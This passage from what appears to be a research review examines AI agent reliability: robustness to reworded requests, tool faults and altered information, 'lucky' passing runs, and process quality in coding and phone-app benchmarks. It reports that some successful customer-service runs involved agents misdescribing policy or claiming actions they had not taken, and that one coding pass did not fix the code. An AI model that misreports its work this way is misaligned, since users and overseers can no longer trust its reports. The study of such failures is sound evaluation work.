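Combining the four kinds of insertion lowered success by 34 points, twice the 17-point total of their separate effects, even though the software limited each kind to keep the program about as long as with one kind alone. The combination also doesn't meet the requirement that a small change add little work. Across all models, agents made 4,440 tool calls on the original programs, 4,535 on the renamed ones and 8,776 on those with all four insertions.

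Agents ran out of tokens in 97.9% of the failures and submitted three wrong answers in only 1.1%. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the changes made agents work harder but did not usually lead them into faulty reasoning. Setting models to reason at greater length made little difference, though it clearly helped two of the three models tested on AGNI's variants.

Three of the 16 exercises inflate the average success rates on obfuscated programs. In these three, the agent only has to run the program, which works just as well when the code is unreadable, and nearly every model solved every version. If we count all three as passed, the success rate on obfuscated versions of the other 13 was only 5% to 12%.

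### Reworded requests and faulty tools

The robustness experiments of Rabanser and colleagues cover 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench whose answers other researchers had verified. Each agent attempted every task five times in its original form. The researchers then made three kinds of change:

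- **Wording:** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Form:** Field names, dates and the layout of tool responses changed. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".
- **Faults:** Tool calls met time-outs, server errors and similar problems with a probability of 20%.

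These changes provide three of the study's twelve metrics. Four others measure consistency, three measure how well agents predict their own success, and two measure safety. The robustness scores are the capped accuracy ratios described earlier, so 1 means no loss. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which carries the latest results, gives these scores for the 15 agents:

| Change | Lowest | Median | Highest | Agents at 0.95 or above |
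| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Form | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Wording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 2 |

Faults barely affected most agents, but nearly all lost some accuracy when the wording of a request changed. Princeton's *Key Findings* calls this counterintuitive, since a failed tool seems a more serious problem than a casually typed request.

Part of the explanation may be that few faults reached the agents. In the published procedure, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail. With faults injected into 20% of calls, that happens in 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about four in five runs with ten tool calls would show the agent no errors. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence of how an agent responds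 to errors.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) returned the errors directly to the agents, which had to recover by themselves. The benchmark has 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two harnesses, and ran every configuration twice. When agents faced one type of fault at a time, they passed 79 of 80 runs with time-outs, 78 with truncated responses and 75 with rate limits, where a tool temporarily refuses further requests. With a mixture of faults, they passed 77. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but differences of one to four runs are too small to rank the faults.

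These results support the view that agents usually cope when a tool fails and reports an error. But elsewhere in the paper, Gupta reports losses from faults of 7.5% in one harness and 10% in the other. Those losses are hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate under mixed faults, unless they also include losses from reworded tasks.

Rewording had a clearer effect. Gemini's pass rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original instructions to 88.1% (141 of 160) with the most heavily altered ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 95% to 88.8%. But these alterations went beyond paraphrase and could include irrelevant remarks and corrections in the middle of the task. The reported results don't support Gupta's claim that pass@1 overestimates reliability by 20% to 40%. Even with reworded tasks and faults together, the share of tasks that Gemini passed twice in a row fell by only about 13 points.

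In the Princeton study, the effect of paraphrasing depended on the kind of task. Most of the stronger models lost very little on the airline tasks, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks allow only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does little damage. On an open web question, a similar misreading may start the agent on a completely different search.

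Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the difficulty of the task. In one published example, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands was paraphrased as a question about the population of Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Other paraphrases could have made questions harder by dropping a detail, which matters on GAIA because the final answer must match the reference almost exactly. Capping the score at 1 makes this worse by hiding gains from easier wording. Even if every paraphrase preserved the difficulty, the cap would hide chance gains but keep chance losses, so an agent unaffected by paraphrase would still score slightly below 1 on average.

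### Missing, irrelevant and false information

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changed the information that agents receive from four sources: the user's request, the written procedures for the task, context carried over from earlier work, and the tool descriptions. For each source, it removed something the agent needs, added something irrelevant or inserted something false, which gives 12 kinds of variant.

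The researchers applied each of the 12 changes to 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, the benchmark of professional office work, and 25 from Toolathlon. Ten models attempted each version once in the same harness, so every model had 25 runs on unaltered tasks and 300 on altered ones in each benchmark. The table gives the scores before and after the changes, with the share of the original score lost in brackets. APEX-Agents scores include partial credit.

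| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (11.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 (14.1%) | 24.0 → 16.4 (31.7%) |
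| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 (15.5%) | 16.0 → 8.3 (48.1%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 (43.1%) | 12.0 → 7.1 (40.8%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (55.6%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 (40.5%) | 24.0 → 18.7 (22.1%) |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 (21.8%) | 25.0 → 18.4 (26.4%) |

Not all of these changes are minor. When information is missing, the agent has to notice the gap and ask the user. In one example, the notes for a company acquisition leave out a figure that the calculation needs. The correct answer stays the same, but to reach it the agent must ask a question that the original task didn't require. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change.

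Irrelevant additions are closer to minor, because the goal, the method and all the necessary information remain. On APEX-Agents, they did more damage on average than missing or false information. This is good evidence that some agents fail when nothing essential to the task has changed. (The comparisons between kinds of change use only five of the ten models.)

A second language model checked that each variant was still solvable, which is weaker evidence than a working solution. But GPT-5.6-Sol scored 80.6 on the altered APEX-Agents tasks, so most of those must be solvable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the changes, which may have given it an advantage.

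Some differences between models are unreliable because each unaltered task was run only once. On Toolathlon, GLM-5.2 has the largest relative loss, at 55.6%, compared with 40.8% for Qwen3.8-Max. Both score 7.1% on the variants, so the whole difference comes from GLM-5.2 passing four of the 25 unaltered tasks and Qwen3.8-Max passing three.

For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, we can use the published numbers to check whether altering a task turned failures into passes as well as passes into failures. The model passed seven unaltered Toolathlon tasks but failed 20 of their 84 variants. The 64 it passed make up 21.3% of all 300 variants, almost exactly its reported score of 21.4%, so it must have passed practically none of the 216 variants of tasks it had failed in their original form. If the 20 losses were just luck, we would expect a similar number of gains, so the changes probably caused most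 of the losses.

Xu and colleagues then read the trajectories of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a variant after passing the original, 20 from Toolathlon and 10 from APEX-Agents. In 27 of them, the agent never noted that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it stated a problem clearly but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. It never raised the possibility that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was accepting a false value and carrying it through to the result.

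These 30 runs don't show that doubt would have helped, because the audit left out the variants that the agent passed, where it may have been just as unsuspecting. The audit also covers only ten of the model's runs on APEX-Agents, where a fall from 88.0 to 47.0 over 300 runs is equivalent to 123 complete failures. Most of the loss must therefore come from other runs, for example those that lost partial credit.

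Changes to the tools suggest one reason why false information is hard to handle. With Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description, for example to claim that a file reader accepts only certain file types, caused a net loss of four passes in 19 variants. Adding a nonexistent tool lost one pass in 23 variants, and removing a tool lost one in 19. Xu and colleagues note that a false description produces no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider. The numbers are tiny, but the explanation fits the evidence on faults, since a time-out error gives the agent a reason to try again and a plausible false value does not.

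Even when Hunyuan-3-High passed a variant, it used 73% more tokens on average than in its successful runs on unaltered tasks. The median hardly changed, so most variants took little extra work, while a few led to very long runs.

### Does a variation just make the task harder?

A sceptic of the distinction between capability and robustness could argue that any variation that lowers the pass rate has simply made the task harder, so a test with variants would be another test of capability.

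This is largely right about the combined changes in *Capture the Flags*. The agents needed about twice as many tool calls, and nearly all their failures came from the token limit. Some would probably have passed with a higher limit, and others may lack the skill to work through such complicated code. Either way, a fall from 98% to 64% isn't evidence that they fail under minor changes. Missing information also makes a task harder, since the agent must recognise what it lacks.

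Added difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the losses from paraphrase and irrelevant material, because those changes barely alter the work. It also doesn't explain why models that do equally well on the original tasks can differ so much on the variants. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on APEX-Agents, but on the same 300 variants they scored 54.1 and 36.4. The difference could be called another capability, such as ignoring distractions, but an evaluator would still need the variants to find it.

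Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' robustness to faults and to format changes was about the same at all three of GAIA's difficulty levels. This is further evidence that such changes don't work like extra difficulty, which should do the most damage on hard questions, where agents have the least ability to spare. However, most of the robustness scores were close to 1, so there was little room for that pattern to appear.

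An evaluator can test the objection by giving agents more tokens on the variants. If the gap closes, the change mostly added work. If agents still fail with plenty of tokens left, something other than the extra work is defeating them.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Separate tests of consistency and robustness might become unnecessary if agents became capable enough, since an agent that passed every task in every run and on every variant would be both consistent and robust. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds at perfect accuracy but argue that current agents are far from it. Developers also keep replacing mastered benchmarks with harder ones, so agents with equal scores are likely to keep differing in consistency and robustness in ways the scores don't show.

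Their data suggest that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. They combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, with equal weights. The table compares averages for the five most accurate and the five least accurate agents, calculated from the figures on the tracker:

| Measure | Five most accurate | Five least accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 77% | 33% |
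| Overall reliability | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Predictability | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Robustness, all three kinds | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Robustness to wording | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Most of the difference in overall reliability between the two groups comes from predictability, while consistency and robustness differ much less. Part of the predictability gap follows automatically from accuracy. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and its result, which counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An agent that always stated complete certainty would get a score equal to its accuracy, and could raise it by solving more tasks even though its stated confidence never changed.

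According to Princeton, the newest models are noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but they are only slightly more reliable on tau-bench, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

This trend is weaker evidence than it may seem. It comes from two benchmarks with one harness each, and the latest model dates from May 2026. Scores for faults and format were already close to 1, so better models had almost no room to improve. Harder tests might have separated the models more clearly. The researchers also had to correct their measure of outcome consistency, because an earlier version gave zero to every task with mixed results. *New Paper*, the post that announced the study, calls the findings tentative.

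*AgentPerturb* provides some evidence that more capable models are more robust. Its three most capable models by an independent index, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, lost an average of 8% on APEX-Agents and 17% on Toolathlon, while the other seven lost 27% and 35%. With only ten models, the overall relationship between capability and robustness was weak and not statistically significant.

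Even if more capable models are more robust on average, capability is a poor predictor of how robust a particular model is. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 60 and 58 on the index, but lost 2.5% and 43.1% on APEX-Agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came first of the ten models on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks but seventh on the variants.

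## Runs that pass although the strategy broke down

An agent can get the right result even after its strategy has broken down. The sales agent, for example, kept repeating a faulty query until it happened on an old spreadsheet. Tests with altered tasks don't reveal such runs either if they record only results.

Successful runs often contain faulty steps. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) contains 1,000 agent runs from four benchmarks, with a label for each step. Successful runs from all four benchmarks include incorrect steps, though in a lower proportion than failed runs. Two larger studies, one of coding agents and one of agents that operate phone apps, tried to measure how badly a successful run can go.

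### Comparing a run with other passing runs

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (*AGENTLENS*, 2026) studied eight models on SWE-bench Verified tasks in the open-source harness OpenHands. With their method, AgentLens, they judge a run by comparing it with other runs that passed the same task. The method needs at least five passing runs per task, so the study covers 47 tasks, with 1,136 passing and 679 failing runs.

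Software first labels each step as exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing source code), verification (running tests or checking an edit) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what the agent has already done, so opening a source file counts as exploration before the agent edits it and as verification afterwards. These labels matched the consensus of seven annotators in 93.8% of the cases checked.

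AgentLens then merges five passing runs into a branching graph called a prefix tree acceptor. It treats two steps as the same if, for example, they read overlapping parts of a file or run similar searches. If two runs begin with the same search and open the same file, but one then edits a function and the other edits the code that calls it, the graph has a shared beginning and two branches. A new run can match either branch. AgentLens never uses a run to build the reference it is scored against.

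The score that decides a run's rating is a weighted sum, with every term on a scale from 0 to 100:

q = 0.25 coverage + 0.25 coherence + 0.18 stage completeness + 0.12 workflow similarity + 0.10 alignment + 0.10 outcome

Coverage is the share of steps on the best-matching route that the run also took. Stage completeness is the share of the reference's kinds of step that the run matches at least once. Workflow similarity compares the order of the kinds of step, and alignment compares the individual steps and their order. Outcome is 100 for a pass. Coherence measures whether the run keeps moving forward:

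coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

Going from exploration to implementation is a forward move, and going from verification back to exploration is a backward one. In a blind retry, the agent repeats much the same action without working out why it failed. A run with six forward moves, two backward moves and four blind retries among twelve moves has a coherence of 0.75 × 0.67, or about 0.5, which counts as 50 points in the sum.

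Of the passing runs, 229 (20.2%) scored 70 or more ("Ideal"), 785 (69.1%) scored from 47 up to 70 ("Solid"), and 122 (10.7%) scored below 47 ("Lucky").

The boundary at 47 is somewhat arbitrary, because Sahoo and colleagues apply it to q but derived it from a different score. That score combines alignment, coverage and coherence with a comparison of how the kinds of step are spread over the early, middle and late parts of a run. In a pilot with other tasks, a threshold of 46.4 on it best separated passing from failing runs, and they rounded this up to 47. When they rebuilt the references from another selection of passing runs, the Lucky share fell to 8.3%.

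### Five kinds of lucky pass

A set of rules sorts the 122 Lucky runs into five kinds:

| Kind | Runs | What the agent did | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a quick fix in at most eight steps and never tested it | 34,000 |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Kept trying until something worked | 857,000 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Made a partial fix that the tests accepted | 162,000 |
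| Excessive exploration | 5 | Searched at length without focus | 1,377,000 |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | Found a sound solution unlike the reference | 233,000 |

The "divergent but valid" runs aren't really lucky. In one of them, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and tested the fix. The run scored only 37 because it covered just 11.3% of the reference. Without this group, the Lucky share is 9.4%.

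Only brute force and excessive exploration are clearly strategy breakdowns. Together they make up 47 runs, or 4.1% of all passes. Of these, GPT-4.1's run on a one-line fix to Django used the most tokens, at 2.6 million. The tests passed at step 43, but the agent kept rereading the same directories for another 57 steps.

However, Ideal runs also contain breakdowns, and more often than Lucky runs do. AgentLens found blind retries in 44.5% of Ideal runs and 39.3% of Lucky runs. It found regression loops, in which the agent keeps falling back to earlier work, in 47.6% of Ideal runs and 18.0% of Lucky runs. But each blind retry wasted more steps in Lucky runs, at 11.4 compared with 2.7 in Ideal runs.

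The formula partly explains this odd result. Ideal runs tend to be longer, which gives them more chances to contain a loop, and 65 of the 100 points depend on resemblance to the reference. A four-step run can match only a few steps of a long reference, so it scores low even if none of its steps are wasted. The Lucky label is therefore better at identifying unusual passing runs than at identifying runs in which the strategy broke down.

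### Pass rates and lucky rates

The models differ far more in their share of lucky passes than the overall figure of 10.7% suggests. The quality ranking in this table uses each model's average score q over its passing runs:

| Model | Pass rate | Lucky share of passes | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% | 2 | 1 |
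| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% | 8 | 3 |

Every model changes rank, though the top two only swap places. GPT-4o rises from eighth to third. The quality order stayed the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't rise just because it solved easier tasks. It works in an orderly way when it succeeds, but it still fails about two thirds of its runs.

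The kinds of lucky pass also differ by model. Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified runs. GPT-4.1 produced 18 of the 42 brute-force runs and all five runs with excessive exploration. The two Codex models produced 26 of the 41 incomplete implementations. A developer could make Opus 4.6 test its edits and stop GPT-4.1 once the tests have passed.

### Wrong turns in phone apps

*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares runs with a map of the app instead of with other runs. Its benchmark, GraceBench, has 169 tasks in ten mobile apps for uses such as shopping, maps, music and video. For each app, an exploring agent recorded which screens exist and which taps or swipes lead from one to another. The resulting graphs have 2,909 screens and 3,116 transitions. Each task has its own part of a graph, with the screens and transitions that lead towards the goal,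 including alternative routes.

Each agent operates a real Android phone and may take up to 15 actions. An automated evaluator uses a video of the run to match each step to the graph and gives it one of four labels:

- **On path:** the step follows a valid transition for the task.
- **Stagnation:** nothing meaningful changes on the screen.
- **Deviation:** the agent leaves the part of the graph that belongs to the task.
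- **Recovery:** the agent returns to it.

Human experts checked a sample of about 10% of the steps. The labels give three measures:

deviation rate = deviating steps / all steps

loop burden = steps inside loops / all steps, counting only runs that contain a loop

recovery ability = average over all deviations of 1/n if the agent returns after n steps, and 0 if it never returns

For example, an agent that leaves the path at the third of ten steps and returns at the fifth has a deviation rate of 0.2, because two of its steps were off the path. It took two steps to return, so its recovery ability is 0.5.

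Eleven models attempted every task twice, once with a short statement of the goal and once with step-by-step directions, which makes 3,718 runs. With the directions, they scored as follows:

| Model | Success rate | Deviation rate | Loop burden | Recovery ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.8% | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.1% | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
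| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.5% | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.7% | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 32.5% | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 27.2% | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23.7% | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 16.6% | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10.1% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.1% | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Of the 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51.24%) contained at least one deviation or loop. The published percentages imply that 351 of these had only deviations, 126 had only loops and 186 had both. The 51.24% share is much higher than AgentLens's 10.7%, mainly because a single wrong tap is enough for a run to count.

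GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest success rate and the lowest recovery ability. Both are also true with the short instructions, where it succeeds on 63.9% of tasks and scores 0.453 on recovery. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which completed 12.4% of those tasks, scores slightly higher on recovery, at 0.457.

The most successful agent isn't necessarily the worst at dealing with errors, because recovery ability covers only the deviations that an agent actually makes. A weak agent may often open the wrong menu and get back with one tap, while a strong agent that avoids such easy mistakes has only the hard ones to recover from. To compare the models fairly, an evaluator would have to start them all from the same wrong screen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't allow them to rank models by how well they handle errors.

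### Runs with equal outcomes

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of successful runs in which two models had received the same instruction for the same task and completed the same share of the required transitions. The deviation rates still differed by at least 0.2 in 23% of 1,779 such pairs. Loop burden differed by at least that much in 42% of the 101 pairs in which both runs had a loop, and recovery ability did so in 53% of the 287 pairs in which both agents had left the path.

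The recovery result is less striking than it looks. An agent that returns after one step scores 1 and one that returns after two scores 0.5, so one extra tap is enough to exceed the threshold. Each model also ran only once per task and instruction, and two runs of the same model might differ just as much.

Some of the variation does come from differences between the models. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split the tasks into two halves and ranked the models on each. With detailed instructions, the rankings by deviation rate had an average correlation of 0.95, so a model that often strays on one set of tasks also tends to stray on others. The correlation for recovery ability was only 0.60.

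### Waste, recovery and missing checks

An agent can pass even though it wasted steps, made an error and recovered, or never checked its work. These faults have different consequences, but a single quality score does not distinguish between them.

GPT-4.1 took 57 unnecessary steps on Django after the fix was in place and the tests had passed. The only harm was the cost of running them.

GPT-5.2-Codex searched the wrong directory for four steps while fixing a bug in the plotting library matplotlib. It then found the right one, reproduced the bug, made one edit and tested the result. AgentLens classifies this run as brute force and counts 12 of its 18 steps as wasted, though most programmers would probably consider it ordinary work.

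Missing checks are a different problem, since a run without them can still be short and orderly. Sahoo and colleagues report that 94.3% of Lucky runs lack verification, but in their breakdown only 57 of the 122 had no verification step at all. The larger figure presumably includes runs that did some checking but less than the reference. GraceBench has no label for verification, so an agent that takes the shortest route and never confirms the result gets a perfect process score.

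### When a detour is sensible

GraceBench counts opening a menu outside the task's part of the graph as a deviation, even when the agent is only exploring, as a person would in an unfamiliar app. Agents deviated in 46.1% of successful runs when they received only the goal, compared with 36.8% when they received directions. They succeeded about equally often in both conditions (655 and 639 times), so much of the extra deviation may have come from looking for the route.

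Step counts can also be misleading for coding agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents and found that, among agents attempting the same task, those that succeed tend to take more steps than those that fail. It also found that success is associated with spending a larger share of the run on validation.

Exploration stops being sensible when the agent learns nothing from it. Loops are therefore better evidence of a breakdown than deviations, and 312 of GraceBench's 1,294 successful runs (24%) contained a loop. Even that figure may overstate how many runs broke down, because the loop measure can include repeated waiting, which is reasonable if a screen is slow to load.

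Recovery also deserves credit because an agent that notices and corrects a mistake has shown some execution robustness, while a flawless run doesn't show what the agent would do if something went wrong. AgentLens's coherence formula can penalise recovery. Suppose an agent reads the code, edits it, runs a test that fails, goes back to reading, edits again and passes the test. It has made four forward moves and one backward move, so its coherence is 0.8. An agent that reads the code, makes one edit and stops gets 1.0, though it loses points elsewhere for skipping verification.

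GraceBench measures deviation and recovery separately, so we can see whether recovery helps. Among 1,035 runs matched by task, instruction and progress at the time of the first deviation, agents that returned to the path within three decisions succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% for agents that did not. Some of this difference may be because the agents that recovered had made mistakes that were easier to fix.

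### Would the agent pass again?

In ordinary language, a pass is lucky if the agent would usually have failed the task. A single run, however untidy, can't show how likely the agent was to succeed. Neither study shows that an agent is more likely to fail its next attempt after a "lucky" pass than after any other pass. GraceBench can't test this because each model ran each task only once per instruction. Sahoo and colleagues have an average of nearly five runs per model and task, but they don't report testing this.

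For each passing run, an evaluator could use the AgentLens data to calculate how often the same model passed the same task in its other runs, then compare the results for Lucky and Solid passes. The comparison would have to allow for differences between tasks, because ten tasks accounted for 63.1% of the Lucky passes.

One of those tasks suggests that the answer may vary by kind. In at least six runs, Opus 4.6 fixed a problem in the machine-learning library scikit-learn without testing the fix, and AgentLens rated those runs Lucky. An agent that succeeds six times in the same way probably isn't relying on luck. Its confidence may be justified, but it would still miss the occasional mistake that a test would catch.

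Most passes are repeatable. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each and passed 68% of the runs. It passed 77 of the tasks all eight times, and those tasks account for about three quarters of its passes. A few clumsy steps are therefore not enough evidence to call a particular pass a fluke.

### When the process matters in itself

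Many users reasonably care only about results. If an agent finds the right song or fixes the bug, it rarely matters that it opened the wrong menu first. Judging an agent by its results is reasonable when somebody has checked the result properly and the extra steps take little time or money and have no lasting side effects.

A successful run can still do harm when its steps have effects that the agent can't undo. GraceBench excluded payments, orders and changes to accounts, so detours in its tasks could do little damage, but the same stray taps in a banking app could send money to the wrong person. A false statement to a customer is also hard to take back. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such problems in the successful runs of three models on tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They still counted a run as successful only if the agent had followed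 company policy, described the policy and the data truthfully, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed this stricter standard, depending on the model and the type of task. A language model judged the runs, and a manual review of 131 rejected airline runs upheld about 94% to 95% of its verdicts. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which reversed their order. GPT-5 completed 87% of the retail tasks properly at least once in four attempts, close to its ordinary pass@4 of 92%. But it completed only 24% of them properly all four times, compared with an ordinary pass^4 of 58%. GPT-5 could therefore complete most of the retail tasks properly but did so inconsistently, and the ordinary pass rate partly hid this inconsistency.

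Token use is a simpler reason to look at the process. The average brute-force pass used 25 times as many tokens as the average unverified pass. But unverified passes are a poor baseline for efficiency, because they use fewer tokens partly by skipping the tests.

The process also matters when the tests are weak, because a pass is then weak evidence of good work. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the 41 incomplete implementations to gaps in the tests, but they infer this mainly from low overlap with the reference and don't run stronger tests to find out how many of the fixes are wrong. In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex passed a task from the Requests library after writing a script that reproduced the bug, without editing the library itself. Unless the record is incomplete, the original faulty code passed the tests. An unusual trajectory is a good reason to check whether the result is correct.

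Finally, developers use passing runs to train other models, which learn to imitate the detours along with the solution. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, ranked passing coding runs by how well the agent narrowed its search, matched its actions to its stated intentions and responded to errors. They then trained copies of the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on equally large sets of 1,024 runs and tested them on SWE-bench Verified:

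| Training data | pass@1 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24.4% |
| Best-ranked passing runs | 27.6% |
| Random passing runs | 24.8% |
| Worst-ranked passing runs | 21.8% |
| Shortest passing runs | 24.2% |

Length doesn't explain the gain, because training on the shortest runs didn't help, and training on well-ranked runs with the same lengths as the random set still gave 27.0%. But Li and colleagues trained each version only once, and the best set beat the random set by 14 tasks out of 500, which is as much as a score on this benchmark can shift when an identical evaluation is repeated. *ClawTrack* (2026) offers some support from other tasks. Models of three sizes did better after training on 5,000 runs with high process scores than on 5,000 random passing runs. For the 14-billion-parameter model, pass^3 was 30 instead of 8.

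Selecting only tidy runs for training may discard useful examples of recovery. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, warns that filtering for success can remove the failed installations, wrong assumptions and dead ends from which a model could learn to diagnose and recover. Li and colleagues left out very long runs for technical reasons and note that these may contain useful recoveries. Their model trained on the best-ranked runs needed fewer steps than the one trained on random runs, but it varied its approach less after an error (0.19 against 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1). A developer who wants robust agents should therefore remove pointless repetition from the training data but keep the runs in which an agent made a mistake, understood it and changed course.

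## What separates the failed runs of a capable agent from its successful ones

Successful runs can also contain loops, wrong turns and missing checks, so finding one of these faults in a failed run doesn't prove it caused the failure. The best comparison is a successful run by the same model on the same task.

### Why the model and the task must stay the same

An agent's failed runs tend to be longer than its successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports a difference of 12.6% to 82.5% for two coding agents, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that failed runs were 14% to 112% longer across all the agents it studied. Hard tasks produce long runs whether or not the agent succeeds, and agents fail more often on hard tasks, so these differences don't show that long runs cause failure. As mentioned earlier, when different agents attempt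 the same task, the successful runs tend to be longer.

That comparison holds the task fixed but still mixes agents, which may have different habits. Comparing runs of one model on one task removes this problem. The model's abilities and the task's difficulty are the same each time, so something that happened during the run must explain why one attempt passed and another failed.

Software that predicts failure during a run should also be tested by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. A monitor that has only learned to recognise hard tasks will look accurate on runs of different tasks, but a developer can't use it to decide which of two runs of the same task to stop. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore examines how accurate a monitor remains when it has to distinguish runs of the same model on the same task.

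An agent's failed and successful runs on the same task can be compared only where results are mixed. On Toolathlon, 22.5% of model-task pairs had mixed results. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a newer benchmark built from scientific software, 28.0% of pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* classed a failed run as informative on only 21 of 150 tasks. Differences between good and bad runs on tasks with mixed results may not explain why agents always fail other tasks.

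### The tools that successful runs share

Lee used the mixed pairs on Toolathlon to test whether failed runs stray from the usual way of doing a task. Each task's canonical tool set consists of the tools that appear in more than half of its successful runs. Lee excluded runs by the evaluated model's own family so that its own successes would not help define the standard for judging it. The set for a Claude model, for example, comes only from successes by GPT, Gemini and other models.

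If T is the set of tools a run used and C is the canonical set, then

adherence = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

This is the Jaccard similarity, the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no tools.

Suppose the sales agent had separate tools instead of a shell, and the canonical set were list_tables, run_query and write_file. A run that uses all three and also read_file has an adherence of 3/4, or 0.75. Another run uses list_tables and run_query, but then searches the web, sends an email and never writes the report. It shares two tools with the canonical set, and the two sets together contain five different tools, so its adherence is 2/5, or 0.4. The order of the calls and the number of times a run uses each tool don't affect adherence.

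For 488 of the 515 mixed pairs, other families had enough successes to define a canonical set. Adherence averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones, with a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.077. The difference is small. In a task with five canonical tools, one surplus tool lowers a perfect score by 0.17, nearly three times as much. The successful run was closer to the canonical set than the failed one in 59.8% of the pairs. Lee estimates that adherence 0.060 higher goes with a success rate about 5 percentage points higher.

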